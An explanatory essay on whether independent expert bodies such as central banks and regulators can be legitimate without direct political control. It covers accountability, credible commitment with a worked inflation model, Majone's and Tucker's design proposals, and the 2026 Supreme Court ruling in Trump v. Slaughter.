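# The legitimacy of independent expert bodies free from direct political control

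## What independent expert bodies are, and what makes power legitimate

Independent expert bodies are public organisations that use specialist knowledge to decide or advise on public matters, and that elected politicians cannot direct case by case. Examples include central banks, competition authorities, medicines regulators and audit offices. Political scientists call those with the power to decide "non-majoritarian institutions", because their authority does not come from winning a vote. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) gives a widely used definition of such an institution as a governmental entity that holds its own grant of specialised public authority, but that voters do not directly elect and elected officials do not directly manage.

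These bodies can be very powerful. In July 2012, during the euro crisis, Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank (ECB), declared that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. Financial markets calmed down at once. In 2015 the bank began to buy government bonds and other assets, and its purchases came to well over a trillion euros. Bovens and Schillemans (2020), in *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation*, judge that Draghi had more power than any finance minister in the member states, though voters had not elected him. Independent bodies are also common. Bovens and Schillemans cite an inventory by Hanretty and Koop that lists almost 500 independent regulators in almost 100 countries, in seven policy sectors alone, 85 per cent of them founded in the 1990s or 2000s.

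Voters can remove a government if they dislike what it does, but they cannot remove a central banker. If the banker's power is legitimate, its legitimacy must come from something other than an election.

### What the bodies may do

The powers of such bodies range from giving advice to punishing firms. A scientific adviser, such as Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, assesses hazards and leaves the decisions to others. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a testing body inside a government department, checks advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. A central bank makes policy by setting interest rates within its mandate, the set of tasks, goals and limits that a legislature or government has given it. Economic regulators, such as those in telecommunications, commonly write rules for an industry, monitor its firms and fine those that break the rules.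 A safety regulator can often keep a product off the market.

In *The Rise of the Unelected* (2007), which Bovens and Schillemans follow, Frank Vibert instead sorted the bodies by purpose into service providers, risk assessors, regulators, auditors and appeals bodies. His scheme puts the United States Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse to license a drug, in the same class as the German institute. For questions of legitimacy, a body's powers matter more than its purpose. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003) that the need for justification grows with the weight of the interests that a policy may harm. An agency that can close a factory therefore has more to justify than a committee whose advice a minister may ignore, although advice is close to a decision if no minister dares to ignore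 it.

### The parts of independence

Independence comes in degrees, and a body can have one part of it without the others. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) sets out a checklist that Gilardi had used to score how independent regulators are in law. It starts with how long a regulator's leaders serve, whether a single minister appoints them, on what terms they can be dismissed, and whether they can be reappointed. A leader who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. The checklist then covers relations with politicians, including what the regulator owes them by law and who can overturn its decisions. A minister's right to give instructions belongs under the same heading. Money and staff come next. A regulator funded by fees from the firms it oversees does not need to ask the government for its budget, but the fees may tie it more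 closely to those firms. The last items are the regulator's powers to make rules, monitor and impose sanctions.

Gilardi's data cover regulators in 16 European countries and seven sectors. Their scores for legal independence ranged from 0 to 0.83. The median regulator scored below 0.3 in Germany and Austria, and above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy. Regulators of energy, telecommunications and finance had more legal independence than those of food safety and the environment.

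These figures describe formal independence. Actual independence is how free a body is in practice from both politicians and the industry it regulates, which has as much reason as any politician to influence it. If the industry succeeds in bending decisions towards its own interests, the result is called capture. Maggetti assessed actual independence using signs such as partisan appointments, the frequency of contacts, and the "revolving door", the movement of people between a regulator and the politicians or firms around it.

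He then compared formal independence with actual independence from politicians at 16 European regulators, and found almost no relation. The legal scores accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were freer in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications agency were less free. With only 16 cases, the estimate is very imprecise (a slope of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43), so a moderate link could still exist. But the individual mismatches are large enough to make a statute a poor guide to any particular body's independence. Bovens and Schillemans report a survey from seven Western countries in which almost all chief executives of autonomous agencies named central government as their most important stakeholder.

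### Legitimacy and acceptance

Legitimacy is whether a body's power is rightful, judged by reasons, while acceptance is whether people believe it is rightful. A body can have one without the other. A popular agency may use powers that no legislature gave it, and the public may detest a regulator whose mandate and conduct are faultless.

Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, made a similar distinction. Normative legitimacy concerns the arguments that could oblige people to obey a rule they dislike and could easily evade. Empirical legitimacy concerns the obedience that belief in such an obligation produces. He doubted that anyone could measure it well, because people's stated trust in an institution is only loosely connected with what they do, and people who obey may do so from fear of the penalty. Surveys are therefore imperfect evidence of whether people accept an institution's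 authority, and they do not show whether that authority is justified.

In his 2003 paper, Scharpf sorted the arguments modern Western democracies use to justify power as legitimate into two families. Input legitimacy, or "government by the people", comes from responding to what the governed want, above all through elections. Output legitimacy, or "government for the people", comes from solving their common problems effectively. Independent bodies have weak input legitimacy by design. The argument for their output legitimacy belongs to an old tradition, which Scharpf traced from Aristotle and Montesquieu to the *Federalist Papers*. Thinkers in that tradition feared the tyranny of a majority as much as the self-interest of rulers, and wanted institutions that guard public policy against both. Independent courts, central banks and regulators are such institutions.

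Scharpf still linked independent agencies to elections. He noted that legislation usually sets an agency's purposes and means, and that a parliament in lasting conflict with the agency could reverse its choices, or end its independence, by passing an ordinary law. The ECB's mandate is harder to change because it is set out in the European treaties, which the member states can amend only if all of them agree.

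Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, thought the two families left something out. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), she added "throughput" or procedural legitimacy, which comes from how a political system turns the demands it receives into policies. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by the accountability of policymakers and by the transparency, inclusiveness and openness of the process. These criteria can conflict. A regulator that consults widely is inclusive in a sense, but it may hear mostly from business, which may not help its accountability. Schmidt also conceded that the category has unclear boundaries. A lobby group's proposal may count as input when the group voices it, as throughput while officials discuss it with the group, and as output once it becomes policy.

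The legitimacy of an unelected body depends heavily on how far one kind of legitimacy can replace another. According to Schmidt and Wood, scholars often assume that good results can offset a lack of participation. If so, a central bank that keeps inflation low needs little input from voters. Scharpf himself was more careful, and held that strength in one kind of legitimacy could not fully make up for weakness in another. In that case, even the most successful bank needs some link to an election. Bovens and Schillemans add that results are a weak basis for legitimacy in a crisis, when policies may be failing or nobody yet knows whether they work. Schmidt and Wood also argue that good procedure cannot make up for bad results or missing participation, though bad procedure can cast doubt on both.

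### Accountability and control

In everyday political talk "accountability" is a word of praise, hard to tell apart from openness or good conduct. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gave it a narrower meaning that an observer can check. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. It has three steps:

1. *Information.* The actor has a duty to inform the forum about its conduct, and to explain and justify it.
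2. *Debate.* The forum can put questions, and can challenge both the information and the conduct.
3. *Judgement.* The forum approves or condemns, and the actor may then face consequences.

The consequences can be informal, such as public humiliation on television, as well as a fine or a resignation. Someone other than the forum can also impose them. An ombudsman, who investigates citizens' complaints against public bodies, usually cannot enforce anything, but a parliament can take up the findings and press the minister. Bovens insisted, however, that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely passing on information. For a similar reason, he did not count transparency as accountability. A forum can use published data, but officials can publish data without having to answer questions about it.

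Political control is the power of elected leaders to instruct a body, dismiss its heads at will or reverse its decisions. A minister with this power can determine what the body decides. Accountability leaves the decision with the body but requires it to answer for that decision, mostly after making it.

| Power over the body | Kind | What the power amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing it in a particular case | Control | A minister chooses the outcome |
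| Dismissing its head at will | Control | The head stays only while ministers are content |
| Overturning its decision | Control | Ministers put their own choice in its place |
| Demanding reasons | Accountability | The body has to explain and justify what it did |
| Auditing it | Accountability | Auditors examine its spending and performance |
| Judicial review | Accountability | Judges test whether it acted lawfully |
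| Questioning in parliament | Accountability | Members examine its head and pass judgement |

The distinction between accountability and control is sharper here than in Bovens's account, which treats accountability as one form of control among several and counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences. Some cases are borderline. A court that strikes down a regulator's decision has undone it, but the court normally asks only whether the regulator kept within the law, and sends the matter back for a fresh decision. A minister who overturns a decision replaces the expert judgement with a political one. Dismissing an agency head is a consequence of accountability when it follows a hearing and proven misconduct, but it is control when the reason is an unwelcome decision.

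Consider an ordinary case. A medicines regulator refuses to approve a new heart drug because the trials showed little benefit and some serious side effects. The health minister would prefer a different answer, since the manufacturer employs thousands of people in her constituency. Suppose that the regulator has full legal independence. The minister cannot order it to approve the drug, cannot dismiss its head over the refusal and cannot grant the licence herself. The regulator is still a long way from doing as it pleases. It must give the manufacturer its reasons, and the manufacturer can challenge them in court. State auditors can ask why its reviews take so long. A parliamentary committee can summon its head, ask why a neighbouring country approved the same drug, and publish a damning report if the answers are poor. The regulator is free of control and bound by accountability. (Real medicines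 regulators vary: Gilardi's scores showed some with considerable legal independence and others with little.)

A laboratory could be under complete political control and still have almost no accountability. Suppose it belongs to a ministry and tests safety equipment. The minister decides what it tests, can replace its director at any moment and can rewrite its conclusions. Its reports go only to the minister's office, no auditor has looked at its methods, and few members of parliament know that it exists. As Bovens observed, orders and directives do not in themselves require anyone to explain their conduct to a forum. In a parliamentary system the minister is supposed to answer for the laboratory, but this works only if somebody in parliament asks about it.

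Accountability, like independence, may be much weaker in practice than on paper. Under the treaty, the president of the ECB must present an annual report to the European Parliament, and the Parliament's rules call for at least four appearances a year before its economic committee. Bovens and Schillemans nonetheless describe the president as accountable to no parliament. Both descriptions fit the three steps, because members get plenty of information and debate but can impose few consequences. National parliaments do not always use even the powers they have. Drawing on research into European telecommunications regulators, Nesti reports in *Strengthening the Accountability of Independent Regulatory Agencies* that parliaments and ministries generally used hearings to get technical advice and seldom to check the regulator. She found no clear evidence that hearings led to sanctions or changed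 how regulators behaved.

The three main views differ on whether unelected power can be legitimate without political control. Defenders of independence with accountability, the best known of whom is the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, hold that it can if a legislature has set the body a limited task and the body answers for how it carries it out. Defenders of control by elected leaders hold that public power is legitimate only if voters can change how officials use it, through representatives who can direct those officials. Defenders of fair and open procedure judge a body mainly by how it reaches its decisions, and ask whether it is impartial, gives its reasons and hears the people its decisions affect.

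## The case for independence with accountability

Defenders of independence with accountability start from a weakness of elected government, which is that politicians hold power only until the next election. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, borrowed the political scientist Juan Linz's description of democracy as government *pro tempore*, or for the time being. He accepted that this limit protects citizens against the abuse of power, but thought it also does some harm. A minister gains little from a policy whose benefits come only after she has left office. A later parliament can repeal whatever she promises, so people who must plan years ahead have reason to doubt her.

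An independent body does not face voters, so it can keep to a policy that ministers would be tempted to drop. A government that hands over the decision can make a credible commitment, which is a promise about future policy that others believe because the government has made it hard to break.

### Promises that nobody believes

Legislators have other reasons to delegate. Thatcher and Stone Sweet mention a shortage of technical knowledge, the wish to make rules more efficiently and the wish to escape blame for unpopular policies. Majone thought such reasons incomplete. Politicians write tax law in great detail and can hire experts when they need them, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Nor do saved time and avoided blame explain why European governments once created few independent bodies and later created so many. He put the change down mainly to the growing number of policies that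 work only if people trust them to last. A state can force its own citizens, at some cost, to go along with a policy they do not trust, but it cannot force foreign governments or investors. (Thatcher and Stone Sweet add a caution. Governments can meet the same need in many ways, and local history influences which way they choose, so the need alone does not explain the choice.)

Majone's clearest case is the privatised utility. A water company cannot move a treatment works once it is built, so politicians may be tempted to win votes by holding water prices below the company's long-run costs. The company will keep running the works because some income is better than none, but it will never recover the construction costs. A company that foresees this will build too little or nothing at all, which hurts its customers as well as its shareholders. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American states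 created commissions to regulate utilities. Majone reports that some economic historians think the purpose was to take the power away from city governments, which could not promise investors stable treatment.

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) had already described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for everyone if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not pay for flood defences there, but people know that once houses are built, it will be sensible to protect them. They build, and army engineers then construct dams and levees. The government makes the best choice available at each moment and still ends up with a result it wanted to avoid. Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen.

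### The inflation example in numbers

Their best-known application was to inflation. Suppose that firms and workers agree wages a year ahead, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so they hire more people and produce more. Surprise inflation therefore brings a gain, while inflation itself has a cost. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, wrote this down as a simple formula. With convenient numbers it becomes:

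L = ½π² − 4(π − πᵉ)

Here L is the loss to the public, π is actual inflation in per cent, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The term ½π² is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The term 4(π − πᵉ) is the benefit of surprise inflation, which reduces the loss. Like the public, the government wants L to be as low as possible.

By the time the government acts, πᵉ is fixed, because firms and workers have already agreed wages. An extra point of inflation then brings a benefit of 4 and a harm of about π. Whatever people expected, the government does best by raising inflation until the two are equal, at π = 4. People can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent inflation, and output gains nothing because there is no surprise. Inflation still harms the public, and L = ½ × 16 = 8. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero, and L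 would be 0.

An unenforced promise of zero inflation does not work. If people believed it, πᵉ would be 0, and the government could break the promise by raising inflation to 4 per cent. This would reduce the loss from 0 to 8 − 16 = −8, a net benefit of 8. People can foresee this incentive to cheat, so they do not believe the promise.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
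| People trust a promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| The government has bound itself to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The government is free to choose and people foresee its choice | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| People expect 4 per cent and the government holds to zero | 4 | 0 | 16 |

As the bottom row shows, a government that delivers zero inflation when the public expects 4 per cent causes a recession, because wages already allow for price rises that never come. A government that intends to keep inflation low therefore also needs the public to believe that it will before it acts.

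Barro and Gordon asked whether reputation alone could make people believe a government's promise of low inflation. In their model, people who have just seen the government cheat expect high inflation for one period and then trust it again. A government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 in the next period. Since a future loss counts for less than a present gain, the penalty is too small to make that promise credible. If a loss in the next period counts for nine-tenths of a loss today, the lowest inflation the government can credibly promise is about 0.2 per cent, rising to about 1.3 per cent if it counts for only half. A government that expects to lose office soon has less reason to care about the next period, so reputation restrains it less.

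### From a rule to an independent bank

Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules rather than independent experts. They suggested that Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years. Everyone would see when a policymaker broke such a rule. But a simple rule cannot allow for unforeseen events, such as a jump in the price of oil, and keeping to it may then do more damage than the inflation it prevents.

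*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize, describes how the argument moved from rules to institutions. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed letting an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does make the decision. Suppose, in the example above, that the banker gives inflation four times its normal weight. The banker's best choice is then 1 per cent inflation instead of 4, people expect 1 per cent, and the public's loss falls from 8 to ½. A banker who cared only about inflation would bring it close to zero but do nothing to soften a recession. Rogoff's proposal was a compromise between a believable policy and a flexible one.

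According to the Academy, the central bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew heavily on this research. Elected leaders generally kept the power to set the goal and let the bank choose how to pursue it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggested in the Mercatus Center interview *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power* that a left-wing government made the Bank independent partly to protect itself politically. Its rivals expected the left to mismanage monetary policy and lose power as a result. Giving up control of interest rates reduced that risk.

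The government in this model already wants what the public wants, and the public is better off when the government gives up its freedom to choose, so delegation does not set experts against the people. That is the strongest point in the argument's favour, but it depends on the assumption that a single formula can measure the loss to the whole country. The Academy notes that Kydland and Prescott's examples treated all private citizens as identical. In reality, unexpected inflation helps people who owe money and hurts those who have lent it, and a worker in an insecure job may accept more inflation than a pensioner would in return for less unemployment. If people disagree about the weights in the formula, choosing a banker who especially dislikes inflation means taking a side. Barro and Gordon also admitted that economists had not explained very convincingly why inflation is so costly.

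### Powers without legitimacy

A central bank that followed the finance minister's current wishes would choose 4 per cent, as she would. The promise is believable only if the bank is free to refuse her. As Thatcher and Stone Sweet explain, Majone came to describe bodies with this much freedom as trustees. Unlike an ordinary agent, who carries out the wishes of whoever appointed it, a trustee holds its power on behalf of others and may have to use it against the wishes of those who granted it. In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, Majone (2001) wanted this fiduciary principle to be central to how such bodies are governed.

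A body that can defy an elected government needs a justification of its own. Majone argued in 1998 that elected leaders can transfer their powers to such a body but not their legitimacy. The idea goes back to John Locke, who argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature holds its power from the people and so cannot pass it on. Majone observed that modern states had long ignored Locke's ban, but he took the worry behind it seriously. Delegation always has drawbacks, such as the work of choosing and monitoring officials, and he thought the loss of legitimacy was sometimes the largest. In his view, an act of parliament can make a regulator's power lawful, but the power is legitimate only if the regulator also meets standards for how it decides and what it achieves.

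Majone took the United States as his model and concluded that "independence from direct political control does not mean independence from public accountability". The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set out how federal agencies must make rules and decide cases. Judges built on it from the 1960s and came to expect agencies to support their rules with detailed records and findings. Congress also supervises the agencies, and people can take part in their hearings.

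European regulators, in his judgement, were both less independent and less accountable than American ones. British ministers kept powers over the new utility regulators that they could use to apply pressure privately. The first head of the National Rivers Authority, which policed water pollution, resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near his own constituency. English law also gave regulators a motive to withhold their reasons, because courts find it hard to review an unexplained decision.

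The British case suggests how independence and accountability can support each other. A regulator that must publish its reasons cannot easily treat a firm leniently as a favour to a minister, because it would have to give a defensible reason for doing so. And if it makes its own decisions, it cannot blame the minister when a parliamentary committee asks about them. However, Majone's evidence comes from comparing a few countries. He finds weak independence alongside weak accountability, which does not establish that strengthening one would strengthen the other.

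Franchino (2002) tested part of the theory on 601 provisions of European Union legislation that gave powers to the European Commission, the Union's executive. He distinguished delegation meant to make policy credible from delegation meant to make it efficient. He found, to his surprise, that statutory constraints were generally more common when the aim was credibility, although the simplest reading of the commitment argument implies that legislators seeking credibility should leave the Commission freer. This need not count against Majone, because strict limits in a law can also make a promise firmer. But it does suggest that legislators who give up power to make a commitment credible also want to limit the agency's discretion.

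### Six choices in designing a body

Majone treated accountability as a matter of design. Elected leaders who are not allowed to give a body orders can still decide, when they create it, what it must answer for and to whom. Drawing on Murray Horn's work, he listed six design variables.

| Variable | What elected leaders decide |
|---|---|
| Extent of delegation | How much the body decides and how much they keep for themselves |
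| Governance structure | Whether one person, a commission or the industry itself runs the body, and who appoints its leaders |
| Decision procedures | Whether the body must give reasons, and which groups may take part |
| Overruling | What steps they must take to set a decision aside |
| Resources | On what terms staff work, and whether taxes or fees pay for them |
| Later monitoring | How legislators, ministers, courts, complainants and other experts check the body's work |

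The right design for an independent body depends on its task and on the country's institutions. A change in one part of the design can make up for weakness in another. For instance, a legislature that gives a regulator wide discretion might require fuller procedures in return.

Majone thought the duty to give reasons was the simplest and most effective way to hold regulators accountable. When a regulator has to explain its reasoning, other experts can challenge it, affected people can frame a complaint and judges can review it. An official who knows this is also likely to decide more carefully. The treaties that founded the European Communities required Community institutions to give reasons at a time when no member state's national law imposed a general duty to do so. The European Court of Justice later extended the duty to national authorities that restrict rights under Community law, because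 a person cannot defend a right in court without knowing why an official limited it.

The reasons an expert body gives for its decisions matter only if someone acts on them. Nesti's findings on parliamentary hearings suggest that this depends more on courts and outside critics than on parliaments.

### An override that is neither too easy nor too hard

An independent body has a narrow task, which makes it possible to judge it by its results, but its decisions may have effects far outside that task. Suppose a medicines regulator refused to approve a heart drug, and a factory closed as a result, putting thousands of people out of work. Weighing those jobs against patients' safety involves a conflict of values, and Majone held that only politicians who answer to voters should resolve such conflicts. He therefore wanted elected leaders to have a lawful and open procedure for overriding an independent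 body's decisions.

Majone concluded that an override should be "neither too easy nor too difficult". If a minister can easily overrule a regulator, nobody will believe that the regulator's policy will last, and delegation fails to provide the commitment that justified it. If overruling the regulator is almost impossible, it holds power that no elected person can correct, and it may lose legitimacy.

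Majone's example of a good balance is the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority. The Office can forbid a merger that would create or strengthen a dominant market position, but the firms may then ask the minister of economics for permission. Before deciding, the minister must obtain the opinion of another independent body, the Monopoly Commission, and weigh the Office's findings on competition against the merger's benefits to the whole economy. One minister overruled the Office and disregarded the Monopoly Commission's president to let the carmaker Daimler-Benz merge with the aerospace company MBB. But the procedure makes such interference obvious to everyone and politically very damaging, and Majone reports that ministers seldom use it.

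The procedure also separates two kinds of judgement. The Cartel Office decides how a merger would affect competition, and the minister decides whether some other public purpose matters more. The Office therefore does not have to weigh competition against jobs, and the minister can approve a merger without pretending that it is harmless. By contrast, the Spanish competition law of 1989 left merger control mainly to the government, and the minister did not have to tell the competition tribunal about mergers he approved.

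Majone placed two central banks further along the scale. The independence of Germany's Bundesbank rested on an ordinary law of 1957, which a parliamentary majority could change, so in the long run its policy had to be broadly in line with what elected leaders wanted. In 1990 Chancellor Helmut Kohl imposed immediate monetary union with East Germany against the open opposition of the bank's president, and the bank responded with high interest rates. Each side used its own powers in full view of the public. Majone thought the ECB, whose independence is based on a treaty, was too independent. He considered this partly justified, since a new bank had to win a reputation quickly and no single European government existed to set its targets, but he still thought the treaty could have provided for better accountability.

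### Tucker's tests for what to delegate

Majone's design choices concern how to delegate, whereas Tucker has concentrated on what a democracy may delegate at all. Tucker's *Unelected Power* (2018) starts from the complaint that too much government power already lies in unelected hands. Since the financial crisis of 2008, central banks had bought assets on a new scale, steered the supply of credit and taken on new regulatory powers. Tucker counted them as a third pillar of unelected power, alongside judges and generals. Tucker (2020) called the usual economic defence of independence "not remotely sufficient" to give such institutions a proper place in a constitutional democracy. Showing that society would gain from a commitment does not show that unelected people may rightly hold the power to enforce it.

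Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, an article on an economics blog, reprints the tests that Tucker set out in his book. A legislature should give a policy to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if it meets seven conditions:

1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. Public preferences on the matter are reasonably stable, and a major social cost is at stake.
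3. Elected governments would have real trouble committing themselves to a settled policy.
4. The agency's instruments can be expected to work, and experts outside the agency are able to judge them.
5. The agency will not face big choices about distribution or society's values, or shift political power in any important way.
6. Legislative committees are able to oversee the agency's conduct and, separately, whether the policy as a whole is working.
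7. Society can offer officials enough esteem to hold them to the goal.

Tucker deliberately left expertise off the list. Experts can advise a minister, so the need for their knowledge does not justify taking the decision away from her. This sets him apart from an older tradition, strong in the United States under Woodrow Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt, that gave specialists power because they knew more. The tests do not settle how much freedom a purely advisory body should have, since such a body takes no decisions away from anyone.

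The condition about distribution addresses the weak point in the inflation model. If citizens disagree deeply about who should gain and who should lose, the agency has no single goal to pursue on their behalf, and the choice belongs to people voters can remove. This is a reason to leave taxation to elected politicians, even though they struggle to keep promises about it.

The condition about esteem addresses another difficulty, which is that independent officials can also break promises. They face no election, so something else must make them want to reach the goal, and Tucker relied on their wish for a good reputation. *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (Majone, 2000) gives an example from the European agency that evaluates medicines. The members of its scientific committees represented national regulators and served renewable three-year terms, so a formal checklist would suggest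 that they depended on governments. Majone judged that the committees had nevertheless become more independent, because their members wanted an international reputation for good science. The same motive could also mislead officials whose professional colleagues admire something other than the mandate, but such drift is easier to notice when outsiders can monitor progress toward the goal.

Tucker added precepts for designing an agency, several of which match Majone's. The statute should explicitly state any power to override the agency, and a government that uses this power should do so openly. The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion. Tucker wanted a committee to run the agency, with equal votes and long, staggered terms for its members. More than one elected politician would be involved in choosing them, so that nobody could fill the committee with allies.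 For agencies that deal with risk, Majone preferred a single head who takes full responsibility for the whole process, according to a European Commission record of a 2002 discussion. A single head gives parliament one person to question but is easier for a minister to capture than a committee.

### When the mandate is untidy

Few real mandates fully meet these tests. Money and Banking found that even the US Federal Reserve, a leading example of an independent agency, only partly meets Tucker's conditions. Congress gave it several goals without ranking them. It must also protect the financial system, but no law states how safe the system should be, and much of the relevant information is confidential to particular banks. Its large asset purchases may affect the distribution of wealth more than ordinary interest rate changes do. Money and Banking still judged the case for its independence compelling.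 The Spectator Australia reports that a House of Lords committee found a "democratic deficit" in Britain because the Bank of England's powers had grown while Parliament's means of holding it to account had not.

The case for independence is weaker for some other agencies. Tucker himself cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis, as a case of too much delegation. Americans disagree sharply about how far the state should protect borrowers, and the Bureau's policies and tools were still unsettled. Congress nonetheless funded it almost entirely outside the annual budget.

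Majone argues that accountability must be stronger where the mandate gives an agency less guidance. Elected leaders should keep the agency's field narrow, require it to give reasons and allow courts to review its decisions. They should override it when a decision raises a conflict of values that extends beyond its field. This can handle an occasional hard merger case. It works much less well for a body that faces such conflicts every week, because frequent overrides would destroy the credibility that delegation was meant to create.

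Tucker would change the mandate instead. If an agency has several goals, legislators should rank them, so that it pursues a lower goal only when it has met the higher ones. It should take on a second mission only if the two are closely connected, each passes the tests separately and combining them brings materially better results. Each mission should then have its own committee. For financial stability, legislators could state how often they would tolerate a severe crisis. In an emergency, elected leaders should decide whether to extend the agency's powers. His book chapter *The Problem of Vague Objectives* (2018) covers what he called a nondelegation doctrine for independent agencies, a modern counterpart to Locke's ban. In *Central banking for a post crisis world*, Tucker argued that a statute gives central banks procedural legitimacy, but that they also need substantive legitimacy, and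 for that their power "needs to stop somewhere".

Tucker's answer justifies independence only for tasks that pass the tests, so many existing agencies would have to give up some of their powers or accept more political control. It also depends on legislators agreeing on a specific mandate, which is difficult. Majone himself noted that agreement becomes harder to reach as a law becomes more specific, because each side can see what it stands to lose. Legislators also have a motive to let an agency take the blame for painful choices. If they settle for a vague mandate for either reason, the agency makes the choices about values that Majone and Tucker both reserve for elected leaders.

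## The case for control by elected leaders

Defenders of control by elected leaders believe that expert bodies usually have vague mandates. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, tried to ban nearly all agreements that stop employees from leaving for a rival firm. Economists can estimate how such a ban would affect wages, but they have no special knowledge of whether a worker's freedom to leave matters more than an employer's freedom to make contracts, and citizens disagree about it.

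Justice Neil Gorsuch mentions the ban in his separate opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruling that made a version of this view American constitutional law. He writes that policymaking almost always involves trade-offs between competing values, even when technical experts do it. If he is right, most agencies make political choices too often for Majone's override to handle. Defenders of control conclude that public power is legitimate only if voters can trace it to someone they can remove. On this view, each official must answer to a superior who can dismiss him, up to a leader who faces election.

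Officials of every kind make mistakes, and voters need a way to end a policy they reject without first having to persuade the people who adopted it. This argument does not depend on politicians being wise. It also accepts that experts may know more, since a minister can take their advice, as Tucker pointed out. Independence also delays the effect of an election, because officials appointed by a defeated government may stay in office for years and carry on with its programme.

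### The argument of *Trump v. Slaughter*

The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. A 1914 law let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the faults listed in the law. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three.

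Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion for the majority has four main steps:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed.
2. One person cannot execute all the laws, so the president needs officers to help. The power they use is his and not their own.
3. If he could not remove an officer, that officer could use the president's power against his wishes.
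4. He must therefore be able to dismiss such officers for any reason. Only then do they answer to him, and he to the people.

The argument's democratic force comes from having a single president. In the 1780s almost every American state had a weak governor who could act only with a council's consent. Alexander Hamilton, defending the new Constitution, argued that putting several people at the top "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", since each can blame the others and the public cannot tell whom to punish. James Madison described a "chain of dependence" that ran from the lowest officials up to the president, and from him to the community. Roberts argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789, when it wrote the laws for the first government departments on the assumption that the president could remove their heads. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court upheld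 President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, on the same grounds.

The old law already let a president remove a lazy or corrupt commissioner, but not an honest and diligent one who disagreed with him about which business practices are unfair. The two sides mainly disagree about whether he should be able to remove the second kind. Defenders of control find her protection the hardest to justify, because policy is much of what voters choose when they elect a president, and her good conduct doesn't give them a way to change her policies.

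Roberts also disputed that independence keeps politics out. He argued that agencies outside the president's control tend to depend more on Congress, and quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, in support. Gorsuch cited William Humphrey, who joined the FTC in 1925 after failing to win a Senate seat. Humphrey's main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and perhaps ties to timber firms that had received bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Long terms and protection from dismissal can shield a captured official as easily as an impartial one.

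### What was left of *Humphrey's Executor*

The precedent against the majority's position was named after Humphrey. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him to appoint a commissioner more sympathetic to the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Court ruled that the dismissal was unlawful because the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". The commission filled in the details of laws for Congress and decided cases somewhat like a court, so the justices called its work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

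According to Roberts, later rulings had already undermined this reasoning. The Court treated the power to sue lawbreakers as executive in 1976, and the power to make rules under a statute as executive in 1983. In 1988 it conceded that even the FTC of 1935 had exercised some executive power. The modern commission enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and takes companies to court, where it won a judgment of $2.5 billion against Amazon in 2025. Roberts wrote that the precedent now meant only that an agency with no executive power need not fall under the president's power of removal. The majority overruled anything else that might remain of it.

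What remains could matter for bodies that only advise. Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work, and Roberts recalled an earlier case that distinguished the power to investigate and inform from the power to sue. A scientific office that reported to Congress and had no power to bind anyone might therefore keep its independence, but this would not help an adviser inside a government department, such as CAISI. The majority also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court.

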